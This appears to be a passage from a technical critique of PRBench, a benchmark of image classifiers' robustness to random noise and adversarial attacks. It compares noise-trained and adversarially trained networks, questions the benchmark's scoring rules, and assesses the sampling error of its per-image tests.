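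Architectures can also differ in robustness to random noise without differing in adversarial robustness at a given radius. With standard training, the failure rate at a noise radius of 0.12 was 52.9% for ResNet-18, 26.8% for a small pre-trained vision transformer (DeiT-Tiny) and 11.9% for a much larger one (ViT-Large). AutoAttack with a radius of 8/255 reduced the accuracy of all three to zero. The distance to the nearest adversarial example may still differ between the networks, but it is below 8/255 for essentially every image.

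Noise scores are also of little use for ranking adversarially trained networks. PRBench includes six variants of adversarial training. Among the ResNet-18 networks, the variant with the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack, 44.77%, had the second-lowest failure rate under noise, 0.12. The variant with the highest failure rate had the third-highest accuracy under attack. The correlation between the two scores across all six is about −0.35, but six networks are too few for this to be evidence of a relationship in either direction.

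### Which images count

Wang and colleagues found the opposite ranking under noise. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the noise-trained network correctly classified 92.4% of noisy test images at a radius equivalent to 8/255, and the adversarially trained network 88.1%. Under attack, their accuracy was 0.2% and 40.1%, respectively. Wang and colleagues count an image that the network mislabels without noise as a failure, whereas PRBench excludes it.

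Multiplying PRBench's clean accuracy by its score under noise gives the share of all test images that a network labels correctly both with and without noise. This share is slightly lower than the accuracy under noise, because a network occasionally mislabels a clean image but labels the noisy version correctly.

| Training | No noise | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.08 | Noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
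| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

The ranking at the training radius reverses, and the two studies now agree. Adversarial training makes a network's answers more stable, but a noise-trained network gives more correct answers at moderate noise levels. The adversarially trained network gives as many correct answers only at nearly four times the training radius.

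Zhang and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a network that stays wrong under noise is not usefully robust. They quote another paper's rule that a misclassified image should have a robustness of zero. Under that rule, such images would count as failures, as they do for Wang and colleagues, but PRBench removes them from the average. Removing them probably favours adversarially trained networks, because more of the difficult images are left out of their averages. A fairer test of stability would use only images that every network labels correctly.

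PRBench does not consistently follow its rule of scoring only the images that the network classifies correctly. It reports that the adversarially trained network scores 11.4 points higher under noise on training images than on test images. This gap would be impossible under the rule, because the test score is already 99.63%. The gap is consistent with a score over all images, which would be 83.5% on test images and about 95% on training images.

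The larger radii are also a harsh test of noise training, because an engineer who expects stronger noise can train with stronger noise without extra computation. Wang and colleagues did this at a radius equivalent to about 0.1. Their noise-trained network correctly classified 89.9% of images with noise of that size, compared with 86.1% for their adversarially trained network, but the noise-trained network's accuracy on clean images fell to 87.9%. Adversarial training has a clearer advantage when the noise is stronger than expected. Under Gaussian noise at 0.12, PRBench's adversarially trained network was correct on about 77% of all images, compared with about 66% for the network trained on weaker Gaussian noise.

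Zhang and colleagues suggest there may be little practical need for separate methods that target a low p. That is plausible for a system that also faces attackers. For a medical scanner with known sensor noise and no attacker, noise training is better by the benchmark's results, giving about ten more correct diagnoses per hundred images at the smallest radius.

### What 100 samples per image can distinguish

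At the training radius, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks in PRBench all score between 99.27% and 99.68% under uniform noise. Whether such differences are statistically meaningful depends more on the number of test images than on the number of perturbations. For an average failure rate of 0.37% over about 8,400 images, the standard error is at most 0.07 percentage points, which occurs when each image either always fails or never does. This is small enough for the benchmark to distinguish adversarial training from uniform-noise training, which differ by half a percentage point, but not AT-PR from ordinary adversarial training, which differ by 0.05 points.

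At 0.12, the gap between those two methods grows to 0.61 points, with a standard error of up to 0.33. Even this gap is only between two trained networks, since the tables don't show how results vary across repeated training runs. The AT-PR paper reports, based on 38 networks, that AT-PR improves probabilistic robustness more than ordinary adversarial training does. PRBench only weakly supports this, and AT-PR takes more than five times as long to train.

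The scores for single images are much coarser. PRBench also reports the share of correctly labelled images whose failure probability p is at most 1%. It tests each image with 100 random perturbations, and the image passes if at most one of them causes a failure. An image with a true p of 2% still passes about 40% of the time. Even if none of the 100 perturbations causes a failure, the test only shows, at 99.9% confidence, that p is below 6.7%. Two networks with typical failure probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in a trillion would therefore both get nearly perfect scores. Failures become common enough to count at larger radii, but the scores then measure robustness to stronger noise.

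*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* also bases its results on 100 perturbations per image. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the new method scored 95.53% at a noise scale of 0.1 and ordinary adversarial training scored 95.26%, a difference within sampling error. At a scale of 0.2, the scores were 80.62% and 77.03%, a difference too large to be sampling error. But under a PGD attack, the new method's accuracy was 32.53%, compared with 45.80% for ordinary adversarial training.

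The paper attributes part of the improvement to its weighting. On CIFAR-100 with a larger network, removing the weights lowered the score at 0.2 from 67.12% to 63.98%. With β = 0.001 the weights barely differ from one example to the next, so variation between training runs seems a more likely cause of the drop. Adding the same weights to ordinary adversarial training raised the score at 0.2 in three of the four experiments and lowered it by a percentage point in the fourth.
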